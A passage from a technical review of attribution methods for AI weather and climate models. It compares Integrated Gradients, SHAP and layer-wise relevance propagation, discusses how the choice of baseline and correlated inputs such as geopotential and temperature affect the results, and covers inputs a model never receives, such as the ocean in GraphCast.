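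This adding-up property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness, holds for any baseline. The analyst can use it as a check: if the contributions don't add up to the difference between the two forecasts, the line needs more states. The contributions themselves change a great deal with the baseline:

| Baseline (w, q) | Forecast from the baseline | Difference to explain | Wind's contribution | Moisture's contribution |
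|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 8.08 | 6.4 | 1.68 |
| (8, 3) | 6.065 | 2.015 | 1.28 | 0.735 |
| (10, 5) | 9.025 | −0.945 | 0 | −0.945 |

Suppose that (8, 3) is the average weather for the time of year and (10, 5) is the starting state of another ensemble member. Compared with average weather, moisture added 0.735 to the forecast wind. Compared with the other ensemble member, it reduced the forecast wind by 0.945, because this forecast started with less moisture. Wind contributed nothing in the second comparison because both forecasts started with the same wind. More moisture always strengthens the wind in this model, and the sensitivity to moisture at the actual state is 0.84 whatever the baseline. A negative contribution means only that changing the input from its baseline value to its actual value lowered the forecast.

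The method takes a moderate amount of computation. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per explanation to bring the result to within about 5%. A ten-day GraphCast forecast takes up to a minute, so 300 of them would take up to five hours, plus the time for the backward runs. This is practical for a case study but slow for a forecaster on shift.

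Integrated Gradients also depends on the choice of a straight line from the baseline to the actual state. Any other path along which each input moves in only one direction gives contributions that add up to the same total, but it may divide the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line on grounds of symmetry: two inputs that play interchangeable roles in the model and have the same values should get the same credit. They claimed that only the straight line guarantees this, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of conditions, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods. One set requires, among other things, that contributions add up and that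 an input the model ignores gets no credit. These conditions concern how to divide credit, and they don't require the states along the line to resemble real weather.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to a forecast, imagine starting from the baseline and switching the inputs to their actual values one at a time, in some order. Each switch changes the forecast, and the input gets credit for that change. Because the credit can depend on the order, the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

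Cᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ J(S and i) − J(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. J(S) is the target quantity when the inputs in S have their actual values and all others have baseline values. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and d is the total number of inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before input i. SHAP is a family of methods for computing or approximating these values.

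In the toy model, with a zero baseline, switching on the wind first adds 6.4, and then switching on the moisture adds 1.68. The reverse order gives the same numbers because the two-step forecast is a sum of one term for wind and one for moisture. Shapley values therefore agree with Integrated Gradients here, as they do for any model in which the inputs' effects add up.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can disagree when inputs interact. Suppose the target is w × q², where w is wind and q is moisture. It equals 160 at the actual state and 0 at the baseline, where both inputs are 0. If wind changes to its actual value first, the target stays at 0 because moisture is still 0, and moisture then gets all 160. If moisture changes first, wind gets all 160. Shapley values average the results from the two orders, which gives each input 80. Integrated Gradients raises both inputs together and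 gives 53.3 to wind and 106.7 to moisture, which gets twice as much because it enters the product twice.

Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, in which the output is the smaller of two inputs. Rain might behave like this if it depended on whichever was scarcer, moisture or rising motion. With a baseline of zero and actual values of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with the value 1, because that input is the smaller one all the way from the baseline to the actual values. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients, but they concede that preferring one answer over the other seems somewhat subjective.

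The exact calculation is infeasible for a full weather state, because d inputs form 2ᵈ sets and one GraphCast step has about 471 million inputs. Grouping the inputs reduces the number of sets. If an analyst treated each of GraphCast's 11 weather variables as a single input, covering all places and heights, there would be 2¹¹ = 2,048 sets. Running a ten-day forecast for each set would take up to a day and a half on one chip. The result would show how much humidity as a whole contributed, but not how much of that came from any particular place or height.

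KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of the possible sets of inputs and works with any model. TreeSHAP is exact and fast, but it only works for models made of decision trees. Deep SHAP calculates Shapley values for small parts of a neural network and passes them backward from layer to layer. Higgs and colleagues find that researchers apply SHAP mainly to problems with a moderate number of inputs, and that gradient-based methods are the practical choice for global weather models.

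SHAP also requires a choice of what replaces a missing input. The replacement value can come from a single baseline state or from a collection of past states, in which case the method averages over them. Either way, most of the combinations mix actual and baseline values. A forecast with the actual humidity and the baseline temperature may start from a state that the atmosphere never produces. This problem gets worse as the correlation between inputs increases.

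### Layer-wise relevance propagation and its hidden baseline

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does not follow a path through different weather states. It starts with the forecast value and passes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the inputs. At each neuron, the method divides the neuron's score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

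Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) × Rₖ

Rₖ is the score of neuron k, and zⱼₖ is neuron j's contribution to neuron k, calculated as j's output multiplied by the weight of the connection. The total score stays the same from layer to layer, apart from small losses to the network's constant terms. The method again takes one forward and one backward pass, but the analyst needs access to the network's internal values and must choose a rule for each type of layer.

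Researchers often modify the basic formula above. Dividing by a sum close to zero produces huge scores, so the epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule passes scores back only to neurons that raised the result. The gamma rule also includes neurons that lowered the result, but gives extra weight to those that raised it.

A single neuron shows how much this matters. Suppose that moist air supplies +6 and wind shear (a change of wind with height) supplies −2, so the neuron's output is 4. The rules divide that 4 as follows, with gamma set to 1:

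| Rule | Credit to moist air | Credit to wind shear | State in which the neuron's output would be zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −2 | moist air supplies 0, shear supplies 0 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | 4 | 0 | moist air supplies 2, shear still supplies −2 |
| Gamma | 4.8 | −0.8 | moist air supplies 1.2, shear supplies −1.2 |

The last column gives each rule's hidden baseline. Higgs and colleagues explain that each rule corresponds to a reference state in which the neuron's output is zero, and that the credit is the difference between the actual state and that reference. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a baseline, which people often do without noticing. The basic rule reduces every input to zero, which is why its results resemble those of Input×Gradient in many networks. The alpha-1-beta-0 rule removes just enough moist air to bring the output to zero and leaves the shear unchanged,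 so shear gets no credit.

This baseline is also harder to inspect than one for Integrated Gradients. Each neuron has its own reference, and these references need not correspond to a single weather state that a meteorologist could look at on a map.

Higgs and colleagues advise against the alpha-1-beta-0 rule for forecasts that can go up or down, because weather often depends on a balance of opposing influences and the rule discards one side. The rule can suit questions about what drove an extreme. They cite a 2020 study by Hilburn and colleagues, who used it on a network that estimates radar echoes from satellite data. That network's output cannot be negative, and the researchers were interested in the strongest echoes.

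Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that LRP may assign different scores to the same inputs in two networks that differ inside but give identical outputs for every possible input. Gradients, and so Integrated Gradients, depend only on the relationship between inputs and outputs. This weakness in LRP matters to a forecaster who wants to know what the forecast depends on, but less to a developer who wants to know how one particular network arrives at its result.

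Researchers have only begun to try LRP on AI weather models. In *Exploring Explainability for Graph-Based Weather Forecasting Models Using Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Pruschke and Potthast (2026) describe a first trial at the German weather service, whose AICON model has a design similar to GraphCast's. In such a model, neighbouring points on a mesh repeatedly exchange information. They use a version of LRP that scores chains of points as well as single inputs, which could show the route a distant input took to the forecast. They tested it on a toy model instead of AICON and call their results preliminary. In a full-size model, the number of possible chains would multiply with every round of exchange.

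### What the applications found, and against which baseline

Developers of several neural weather models have used Integrated Gradients to find out which inputs matter to the models' forecasts. An early example is MetNet-2, a Google model that forecasts the probability of rain over the United States up to twelve hours ahead. Its inputs include radar, satellite images and 612 variables from a physical model's analysis. In *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks* (2021), Espeholt, Agrawal and colleagues set every input to its minimum value for the baseline, because the model then forecasts almost no chance of rain. They averaged each variable's contributions over space and over many forecasts to get a single score.

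Radar and satellite images mattered most for forecasts up to three hours ahead. For the one-hour forecast, the snow and cloud water in the air also scored relatively high. Espeholt and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model learned that rain tends to continue. The rotation of the wind at around 250 hectopascals scored low for the shortest forecasts and steadily higher for longer ones, up to twelve hours. Meteorological theory links this rotation to rising air below, which creates conditions for storms. Espeholt and colleagues see the pattern as a sign that the network emulates advanced physics, but a learned correlation could produce the same score.

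RainPro-8, a smaller model for Europe, forecasts rain up to eight hours ahead. Pablos Sarabia, Nyborg and colleagues (2025), in *RAINPRO-8*, applied the same method to it with the same kind of baseline and found a similar sequence. Recent high-resolution radar contributed most in the first hours. Coarser radar images covering a wider area became more important at around four hours, followed by satellite data and the output of a physical model. Visible-light satellite channels contributed little because they are useful only by day.

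Both studies used minimum values as the baseline, so their agreement is little evidence that this was a good choice. Researchers also trained models with fewer inputs, and these experiments are stronger evidence because they confirm the broad pattern without using a baseline. A radar-only version of RainPro-8 scored 0.229 on a standard measure of rain forecasts, against 0.279 for the full model, and it fell further behind at longer lead times. MetNet-2 also lost skill without the analysis variables, especially in the later hours. The experiments don't confirm the finer rankings, however. When Espeholt and colleagues kept only the 260, 150 or 100 highest-scoring analysis variables, the forecasts got worse, so the low-scoring variables also carried useful information.

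The minimum-value baseline describes odd weather. Meteorologists record the west–east wind as positive when it blows towards the east, so its minimum is the strongest wind from the east, not calm air. The baseline combines this wind with the lowest temperature and humidity at every height and every point on the map. A contribution from wind therefore measures the departure from a continent-wide easterly gale in extremely cold, dry air.

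In *Global extreme heat forecasting using neural weather models*, Lopez-Gomez, McGovern and colleagues (2022) chose a different baseline for a model that predicts how far the daily temperature will depart from normal, up to 28 days ahead. They drew a line from a state with every input at its minimum to one with every input at its maximum, and used the point on it whose forecast was closest to normal temperatures. They then averaged the absolute contributions over summer days on land from 2015 to 2019.

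The current temperature anomaly was the most important input throughout. Other inputs and data from earlier days became relatively more important at longer lead times. In forecasts of extreme heat, soil moisture more than seven centimetres down mattered more as the lead time grew, which fits with deep soil drying out slowly. Moisture nearer the surface made no difference. Soil moisture played a much smaller role in forecasts of ordinary temperatures, so an average over all days would have understated its importance for heatwaves.

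The total of the contributions also fell with lead time, which Lopez-Gomez and colleagues connect with the loss of predictive information. This is partly because the model's forecasts drift towards normal temperatures at long range. The model also forecasts normal temperatures from the baseline, so there is less difference to divide among the inputs.

All three studies use a baseline chosen for its neutral output, either no rain or no departure from normal. This follows Sundararajan and colleagues, who recommend a baseline with a score near zero so that the contributions appear to explain the forecast itself. In image recognition, a black image often works. In weather forecasting, an input that gives a neutral output may still be unrealistic. The baseline in the heat study sets every input the same fraction of the way between its lowest and highest values, and that combination may be impossible.

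### One prediction, four baselines

Mamalakis and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline matters, using an example from climate research. They trained a small neural network on 70 simulations from a climate model, covering 1850 to 2100, and tested it on ten more. The network receives a map of one year's average temperatures, with 10,512 grid points, and estimates that year's global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. To do this well, it has to recognise the warming that all the simulations share and ignore the chance variations of a single one, such as an El Niño. Its typical error was about 0.07°C.

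For the simulated year 2022 the network estimated 15.4°C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this one number with four baselines:

| Baseline | Network's estimate for the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the contributions were largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | between 55°S and 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
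| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With the zero baseline, the map shows why the Earth is not at freezing point, and it attributes much of the difference to the tropics. With the average of 1850–1880 as the baseline, it shows which regions contributed to the network's estimate that the world has warmed. The Himalayas stand out on this map but not on the first. A baseline from the end of the century highlights mostly the same regions as the 1850–1880 baseline, with the sign reversed.

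The maps show a contribution only where the input differs from the baseline and the model uses that difference. The Arctic warmed strongly between 1850–1880 and 2022 but contributed almost nothing. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be a reliable guide to global warming. Similarly, the simulated 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, but the network gave it little weight.

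Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline, so in this example the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice of method. This may not hold for AI weather models. The network tested had only 13 neurons in its hidden layers and its task was close to linear, which limits the interactions that make the two methods give different results.

### A stated question, or an arbitrary choice?

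Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the dependence on a baseline is useful. People also explain events by comparison. "Why did it rain?" usually means "Why did it rain when I expected it to stay dry?" When a network sorts images into cats and dogs, the comparison is built in, since an explanation has to show why the answer was one and not the other. A temperature forecast of 15.4°C has no such alternative, so the baseline supplies one. On this view, two maps that differ because of their baselines are correct answers to different questions, as are the three rows for the toy model.

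A map of contributions means little unless its author states the baseline. Methods can be compared fairly only if they share a baseline, and Mamalakis and colleagues warn that researchers may otherwise mistake a difference in baselines for a disagreement between methods. Higgs and colleagues propose using the average weather for the date, another forecast or another ensemble member as the baseline. If one ensemble member predicts a damaging storm and another does not, a forecaster could use the second as the baseline and see which differences in the starting state account for the storm.

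One objection is that the weather has no natural neutral state. The atmosphere always has some weather, so it has no equivalent of a black image, which contains no object. Average conditions look neutral, but averaging over many days removes fronts and storms, and the result may never have occurred. Mamalakis and colleagues can reply that a baseline only has to be relevant to the question, not neutral, and that another ensemble member meets that standard.

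That reply leaves out the states between the baseline and the forecast's actual starting point. Higgs and colleagues note that even when both ends are realistic, the straight line used by Integrated Gradients may pass through physically meaningless states. For example, suppose the air at some point is saturated at 0°C in the baseline and at 20°C in the actual state. Both conditions are ordinary. Halfway along the line, the temperature is 10°C and the humidity is the average of the two values, about 20% more vapour than air at 10°C can normally hold. In the real atmosphere, cloud would have formed long before the air became that humid. The network was not trained on such air, so its gradient there may be meaningless, but Integrated Gradients gives it the same weight in the average as any other gradient.

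Shapley values have a similar problem, because calculating them involves replacing some inputs and leaving others unchanged, which can produce combinations unfamiliar to the model. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that such combinations could distort the results. Higgs and colleagues report that nobody has yet measured how large the distortion is in realistic models of the Earth system.

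Checking that the contributions add up does not reveal the distortion, because their total depends only on the forecasts from the two ends of the line. The total is exactly right no matter how strange the states in between are, but the way it is divided among the inputs, which is what the analyst wanted to know, may be wrong.

If the baseline is close to the actual state, the line between them is less likely to pass through unrealistic weather. But a close baseline also narrows the question to the effect of small changes in the input. Over a short enough distance the gradient hardly changes, so each contribution is roughly the sensitivity multiplied by a small difference in the input. Higgs and colleagues saw this in a simple chaotic system, where SHAP scores began to resemble sensitivities once the replacement values came from real states near the one under study.

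## Correlated, removed and missing inputs

Sensitivities and contributions describe how a model uses an input, but not whether it could forecast as well without it. To test that, analysts shuffle the input's values, mask it, or train a new model without it, then measure how much the forecast changes or gets worse. These methods often give different results, mainly because weather variables are strongly correlated. The correlation also makes gradients ambiguous.

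### Three ways to take an input away

Permutation keeps the trained model and shuffles one input across past cases, so that a forecast might start from Tuesday's winds and some other day's humidity. The importance of input j is the average increase in error:

Iⱼ = (1/N) Σ [ L(y, f(x with input j shuffled)) − L(y, f(x)) ]

Here f is the model, y is the actual outcome, L is a measure of error such as the squared difference, and N is the number of cases. The method takes little compute because it needs no training. It measures how much this particular model relies on the input over many forecasts, not in any single one.

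In occlusion, the analyst replaces part of the input to a single forecast with a neutral value and records the change in the target quantity. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 example in which Ham and colleagues masked patches of the rainfall map given to a network that estimates the year's global mean temperature. The patches that mattered most were consistent with the results of SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

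RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, masks many random areas at once. *GeoXplain* includes a version for the Aurora model. It draws random masks from a coarse grid with cells ten degrees across, and blends one variable with a smoothed copy of itself wherever a mask hides it. The score at location i is the slope of a regression:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (Sₖ − S̄)(Mᵢₖ − M̄ᵢ) / Σₖ (Mᵢₖ − M̄ᵢ)²

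Sₖ is the target quantity under mask k, Mᵢₖ is how visible location i is under that mask (from 0 to 1), and the bars mark averages over all masks. A positive score means the target tends to be higher when the model receives the true value there. RISE needs no gradients, but it is noisy. Two independent sets of 32 masks gave maps with an average correlation of only 0.06, and even with 1,024 masks, each requiring its own forecast, the correlation was 0.68. The tool also applies each mask at every height, so its maps can't show which height mattered.

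Retraining a model without an input measures whether the remaining inputs contain the same information, so the result depends on the data and the training method as much as on the original model. *The Muon Space GNSS-R Surface Soil Moisture Product* (2024) uses retraining instead of permutation because permutation results depend on how an input's values are distributed. It also describes a drawback of retraining, which is that the new model can adjust its weights to make up for the missing input from correlated ones. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since it requires at least one new model per input, and several to separate a real difference from chance.

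### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose that two inputs, a and b, are equal in all past data, and that the quantity to forecast is twice their common value. The models 2a, 2b, a + b and 5a − 3b then all make perfect forecasts. If a and b have a variance of 1, the tests give these results:

| Model | Sensitivity to a and b | Squared error after permuting a | Squared error after permuting b | Squared error after retraining without a |
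|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 2, 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2b | 0, 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| a + b | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5a − 3b | 5, −3 | 50 | 18 | 0 |

Permutation correctly shows that the first model relies on a and the second on b. But the two models' forecasts of real weather are indistinguishable, so the ranking cannot be used to determine whether a or b matters in the atmosphere. Retraining without a does not make the forecasts worse, because b is enough, and vice versa. An analyst who removed one input at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both would ruin the forecast.

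The sensitivities differ because each describes a change in *a* while *b* stays the same, which never happened in the data. Past weather determines only the sum of the two sensitivities, which is 2 in every model. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that gradients avoid the worst problem with permutation because they describe the model close to real data. But even from a state close to real data, changing *a* alone leads away from the data, in a direction that training did not constrain.

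Contributions have the same problem. When a = b = 3, all four models forecast 6. With a baseline of zero, Input×Gradient splits this between a and b as 6 and 0, 0 and 6, 3 and 3, or 15 and −9, depending on the model.

### Why geopotential and temperature overlap

No two weather variables are exactly equal everywhere, but some come close to determining each other. The pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above it. Warm air is less dense than cold air, so a warm layer has to be deeper to produce the same drop in pressure. For the layer between 1,000 and 500 hectopascals, this hydrostatic relation is

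Z₅₀₀ − Z₁₀₀₀ = (R/g) × T̄ × ln(1000/500) ≈ 20.3 × T̄

where Z is height in metres, T̄ is the layer's mean temperature in kelvins, R is the gas constant for dry air and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 266 kelvins, the layer is about 5,400 metres thick. Each additional kelvin adds about 20 metres, with a small correction for moisture.

A model that receives geopotential at both levels therefore has the layer's mean temperature. It could infer the warmth of the air from the temperature inputs, geopotential or any mixture of the two, and the training data would do little to favor one source. The overlap is partial, because the mean temperature does not show how temperature varies within the layer. Still, it makes any ranking with geopotential at the top harder to interpret, such as Rasp and Thuerey's finding about geopotential at 250 hectopascals or the dominance of geopotential in a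 later model's sensitivities. Some of the influence attributed to geopotential may come from the temperature of the air below.

Winds also share information with temperature. Away from the tropics, horizontal differences in temperature largely determine how the wind changes with height, a relation called thermal wind balance. *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026) warns that temperature gradients can repeat information from a network's other inputs wherever this balance holds.

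Changing one of these variables alone creates an unrealistic input. If an analyst warms the whole layer by 5 kelvins and leaves geopotential unchanged, the layer is about 100 metres too thin for its temperature. ECMWF's physical model could not start from such a state, because it calculates geopotential from temperature, humidity and surface pressure. An AI model returns a forecast for any input, but nothing in its training determined what the forecast for an unrealistic input should be.

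### How models behave on unrealistic inputs

Hooker and Mentch tested the effect of correlated inputs on artificial data with a known formula. They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees) and small neural networks on 2,000 cases with ten inputs, and repeated the experiment 50 times. When all the inputs were independent, permutation ranked them correctly. When two of them had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked both above three other inputs with the same true effect, and often above an input whose true effect was 20% larger.

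This happened because shuffling one input of the pair produced combinations far from any training case, where the models had to extrapolate and their outputs were unreliable. In a simpler test, 100 neural networks trained on similar data disagreed much more at points far from the training data than at points near it. Linear models kept the correct ranking because a straight line fitted to this data stays accurate beyond it.

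Retraining instead lowered the rank of the correlated pair, because each input could partly replace the other. Conditional permutation, which draws new values that fit the other inputs, also lowered it. Using real data on hourly bicycle hire, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature looked important under permutation but quite unimportant when they retrained the model. Neither result is a mistake, because the first model used temperature but a new model could predict almost as well from the other inputs.

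*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that extrapolation errors affect every non-trivial measure of importance. The paper's alternatives restrict the new values to plausible ones, which reduces or removes the extrapolation but requires a model of how the inputs depend on each other.

### Weather models that fill in the gap

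In a global weather model, the other inputs can compensate well for a missing variable. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, tested this with their model WeatherCraft. In 32 cases, they replaced one surface variable in the starting state with its average for the date. Over forecasts of 1 to 15 days, the typical error in near-surface temperature was 2.056 kelvins with the true starting temperatures and 2.055 with the average. The results for sea-level pressure and near-surface wind were similar.

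WeatherCraft compresses each weather state into a set of codes before forecasting. This compression alone removed between 45% and 77% of the error in the replaced variable, which suggests that the model reconstructs much of the missing field from the others. However, the forecast scores may overstate the recovery, because Li and colleagues combined the squared errors from all 15 days, and the large errors of the second week could hide a loss of accuracy on the first day. In one example, the replacement changed the next day's temperature forecast by 0.78 kelvins.

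Retraining experiments show that some variables are easier to replace than others. *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (2026) describes a forecasting system that follows weather systems by the infrared radiation they emit to space. The developers retrained it several times, leaving out a different variable each time. Two measures of skill fell by only 1% without geopotential, but by 12.8% and 6.1% without the north–south wind. The developers conclude that geopotential is mostly redundant with the other variables. This fits the physics above, but the experiments don't show that the full system ignores geopotential.

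Adding inputs can make a forecast worse. *A Diffusion-Based Framework for High-Resolution Precipitation Forecasting over CONUS* (2025) reports tests of a rain model for the United States with added physically relevant variables, including the energy available for thunderstorms and the total water vapour in the air column. These variables did not improve the forecasts and often degraded them, which the paper attributes to redundancy, noise and inconsistent patterns between forecast runs. A variable can therefore be central to how rain forms even if adding it to a model does not improve the forecasts.

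### The experiment with 360 networks

*The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) measures how correlation affects attribution maps. It uses artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean grid cells. A formula applies a separate function to each cell and adds up the results to give one number per map, so the true contribution of every cell is known.

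They created maps with nine strengths of correlation, starting from the correlations in real ocean data, and training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and one million maps. For each of the 36 combinations, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then compared the Input×Gradient and SHAP scores from all 360 networks with the true contributions.

Stronger correlation did not reduce the average agreement with the truth. With 1,000 training maps, the average rose at first, perhaps because smoother maps made the task easier. But agreement became much more variable. At the strongest correlations, some attribution maps matched the truth closely, while others were worse than those from weakly correlated data. With a million training maps, the scores were close to the truth at every strength of correlation.

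Krell and colleagues think this variation probably arose because the networks had learned different formulas, rather than because the methods described the networks badly. In tests, the scores matched each network's own behaviour about equally well whatever the correlation. Higgs and colleagues cite the study as an early sign that unrealistic inputs distort attributions, but its results mainly suggest real differences between networks. As in the example with a and b, an attribution can be accurate for one network and still be a poor guide to the atmosphere.

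When the ten networks' attribution maps agreed, they were usually also close to the truth. An analyst who doesn't know the truth could therefore train several networks and distrust attributions that vary between them. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, though, because if training usually led to a + b when the true formula was 2a, the networks would agree on the wrong answer.

It is unclear how far these numbers apply to global weather models. The formula had no interactions between cells, and the networks were simple. The most favourable case had over 2,000 training maps per input, whereas GraphCast learned from roughly 57,000 six-hourly states, each with hundreds of millions of values. GraphCast applies the same weights everywhere on the globe, so one state provides many training examples. But nobody has shown that this is enough to make its attributions stable.

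### Remedies and what they cost

Grouping correlated inputs is the simplest remedy. In the example with a and b, the combined sensitivity is 2 in all four models. Krell and colleagues found that scoring blocks of two by two cells instead of single cells brought SHAP much closer to the truth, and the improvement was larger in the more strongly correlated data. Adding up the single-cell scores within each block worked as well as running SHAP on whole blocks.

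Grouping inputs loses detail. From a combined score for geopotential and temperature, the analyst can't tell which of them the model used. The result also depends on how the analyst forms the groups. An earlier study by Krell and others, *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, examined FogNet, a network that predicts coastal fog, and found that relying on one grouping gave misleading explanations. Some groupings led to opposite descriptions of the same model. The study recommends comparing several groupings. Neighbouring cells make obvious groups, but weather in distant regions can also be correlated, and any threshold for "correlated" is partly arbitrary.

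Pruning removes redundant inputs before training. Higgs and colleagues report that it works for small sets of inputs but is hard to extend to large ones. On a weather map, it would delete grid cells that together form the fronts and storms the model has to recognise. Because pruning requires training a new model, it can't explain one already in operation. If an analyst keeps input a and drops input b, attribution for the new model has to assign all the credit to a, even if b is the physical cause.

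Conditional Shapley values replace missing inputs with values that fit the inputs still present. For the model 2a at a = b = 3, ordinary Shapley values with a zero baseline give 6 to a and 0 to b. The conditional version gives 3 to each, because knowing either input is enough to forecast 6. All four models get the same scores, and none of the calculations uses an unrealistic input. But b gets half the credit in a model that ignores it, because the scores depend on how the inputs are related in the data as well as on the model.

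The conditional version also requires the probability of every missing value given the others. Estimating this for a full weather state would be a modelling problem on the scale of forecasting itself, and Higgs and colleagues note that the necessary assumptions are rarely well supported. Krell and colleagues cite work by Aas and colleagues showing that standard SHAP estimates, which ignore the dependence between inputs, can differ strongly from conditional values even at a correlation of 0.05.

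The remaining option is to perturb a whole physical structure. To warm the lower half of the atmosphere by 1 kelvin, the analyst would also raise the 500-hectopascal surface and every pressure surface above it by 20 metres, and adjust the winds to match. For a small change, this takes no extra forecasts, because the analyst can multiply each sensitivity by the change in that input and add up the results. If a and b both rise by 1, the sum is 2 in all four models.

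Scoring a structure as a whole gives a meaningful answer even where the sensitivities to individual inputs are arbitrary, provided the structure resembles real weather. The analyst must first choose the structure and decide which physical relations it has to obey. The resulting score can't be divided among the structure's parts. Higgs and colleagues list perturbations that respect physical dependencies as a priority for future work.

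### Inputs the model never receives

GraphCast receives no information about the ocean, although the sea heats and moistens the air above it. Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2026), in *Role of the ocean for fast atmospheric evolution revealed by machine learning*, used this gap to study what the model can work out from the atmosphere alone. They describe the best it could learn as

f(x) ≈ ∫ F(x, Y) p(Y | x) dY

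where x is the atmosphere, Y is the unseen ocean and F is the true evolution of the two together. The model averages over all the ocean states that could accompany this atmosphere, weighted by how likely each one is.

They produced 24-hour GraphCast forecasts from 2004 to 2013 and compared the errors in near-surface air temperature with sea surface temperature, and with the difference between sea and air temperature. Over large areas the correlation was negative, meaning that the forecast tended to be too cold where the sea was warmer. This is expected if the real air was receiving heat that the model did not account for. In June, the link with the sea–air difference was strongest in places such as the northern Pacific and the Arabian Sea. In a few regions the correlation was positive, possibly because warm water there led to more cloud, which cooled the surface.

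When Antonio and colleagues replaced the actual sea temperatures with the average for the time of year, most of the correlations disappeared. This suggests that GraphCast has learned the ocean's normal seasonal cycle, which it can infer from the date, the incoming sunlight and the air. Other researchers have found features inside the model that relate to sea ice, which, like sea temperature, is not one of its inputs. The model mainly lacks information about the ocean's departures from normal within a month.

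To estimate how much this matters, Antonio and colleagues fitted a linear correction for each location, using sea surface temperature and the sea–air difference. They trained it on June data from 2004 to 2011 and tested it on June 2013. The typical error over the sea was 0.331 kelvins, compared with 0.333 after correcting for average bias alone. They call this an improvement of around 1%, although the rounded figures give 0.6%. The improvement reached about 0.1 kelvins in the Sea of Okhotsk, but the correction made forecasts worse in some other areas.

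The small overall gain measures only what a linear correction could add to the information GraphCast had already inferred from the air, and is not evidence that the ocean has little effect on the next day's weather. Antonio and colleagues expect the part GraphCast misses to grow at longer lead times. They did not retrain GraphCast with ocean data, so the study doesn't show how much a model could gain by using such data directly.

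A ranking of GraphCast's inputs cannot include the ocean, because the ocean is not one of them, and some of the ocean's influence will be attributed to other inputs. Suppose that tomorrow's air temperature is 0.8 times today's air temperature plus 0.2 times today's sea temperature, all measured as departures from normal. If the sea's departure is on average half the air's, the best forecast from air temperature alone is 0.9 times today's value. The model's sensitivity to air temperature is then 0.9 instead of 0.8, and the extra 0.1 is the effect of the sea. On a day when the sea is 2 degrees warmer than expected from the air temperature, the forecast is 0.4 degrees too cold.

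No attribution method applied to this model could separate the 0.8 from the 0.1, because the model doesn't separate them. A similar limit applies to land inputs. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues found that soil moisture mattered to heatwave forecasts, but they could find this only because their model received soil moisture as an input. GraphCast receives no soil data, so an attribution of its heatwave forecasts could not give soil moisture a score, however much dry ground had contributed to the heat.

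## Influence on the forecast's error, and the value of observations

An input can strongly influence a forecast without contributing to its error. For example, if the analysis has the right humidity over the Azores and the model handles it correctly, that humidity may account for most of the predicted rain but none of the forecast's error. To learn why a forecast failed, or which extra measurement would have helped, a forecaster needs to attribute the error rather than the forecast.

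### The gradient of the error

Let J be a forecast value and y the value that later occurred. The squared error is L = (J − y)², and its gradient is

∂L/∂xᵢ = 2(J − y) × ∂J/∂xᵢ

Each entry in the gradient of L is the ordinary sensitivity multiplied by twice the error. If L adds up the squared errors of many outputs, the outputs with the largest errors have the most weight, and those with no error have none. The backward pass that computes sensitivities also computes this gradient.

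The toy model forecasts a wind of 8.08 from a wind of 10 and a moisture of 4. Suppose that the wind turned out to be 9. The error is −0.92, so the gradient is 2 × (−0.92) × 0.64 = −1.18 for wind and 2 × (−0.92) × 0.84 = −1.55 for moisture. Both are negative, so a higher starting value of either would have reduced the error. A small step against the gradient changes the starting state accordingly:

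xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η ∂L/∂xₖ

Here k counts the steps and η sets their size. With η = 0.1, the first step raises the wind to 10.12 and the moisture to 4.15, and the forecast improves to 8.29. Further steps, each with a new forecast and gradient, bring the forecast to 9. Researchers call the resulting starting values an optimal initial state, meaning the one that gave the best forecast they found.

The method only works after the event, because the error depends on y, which in practice is a later analysis or reanalysis.

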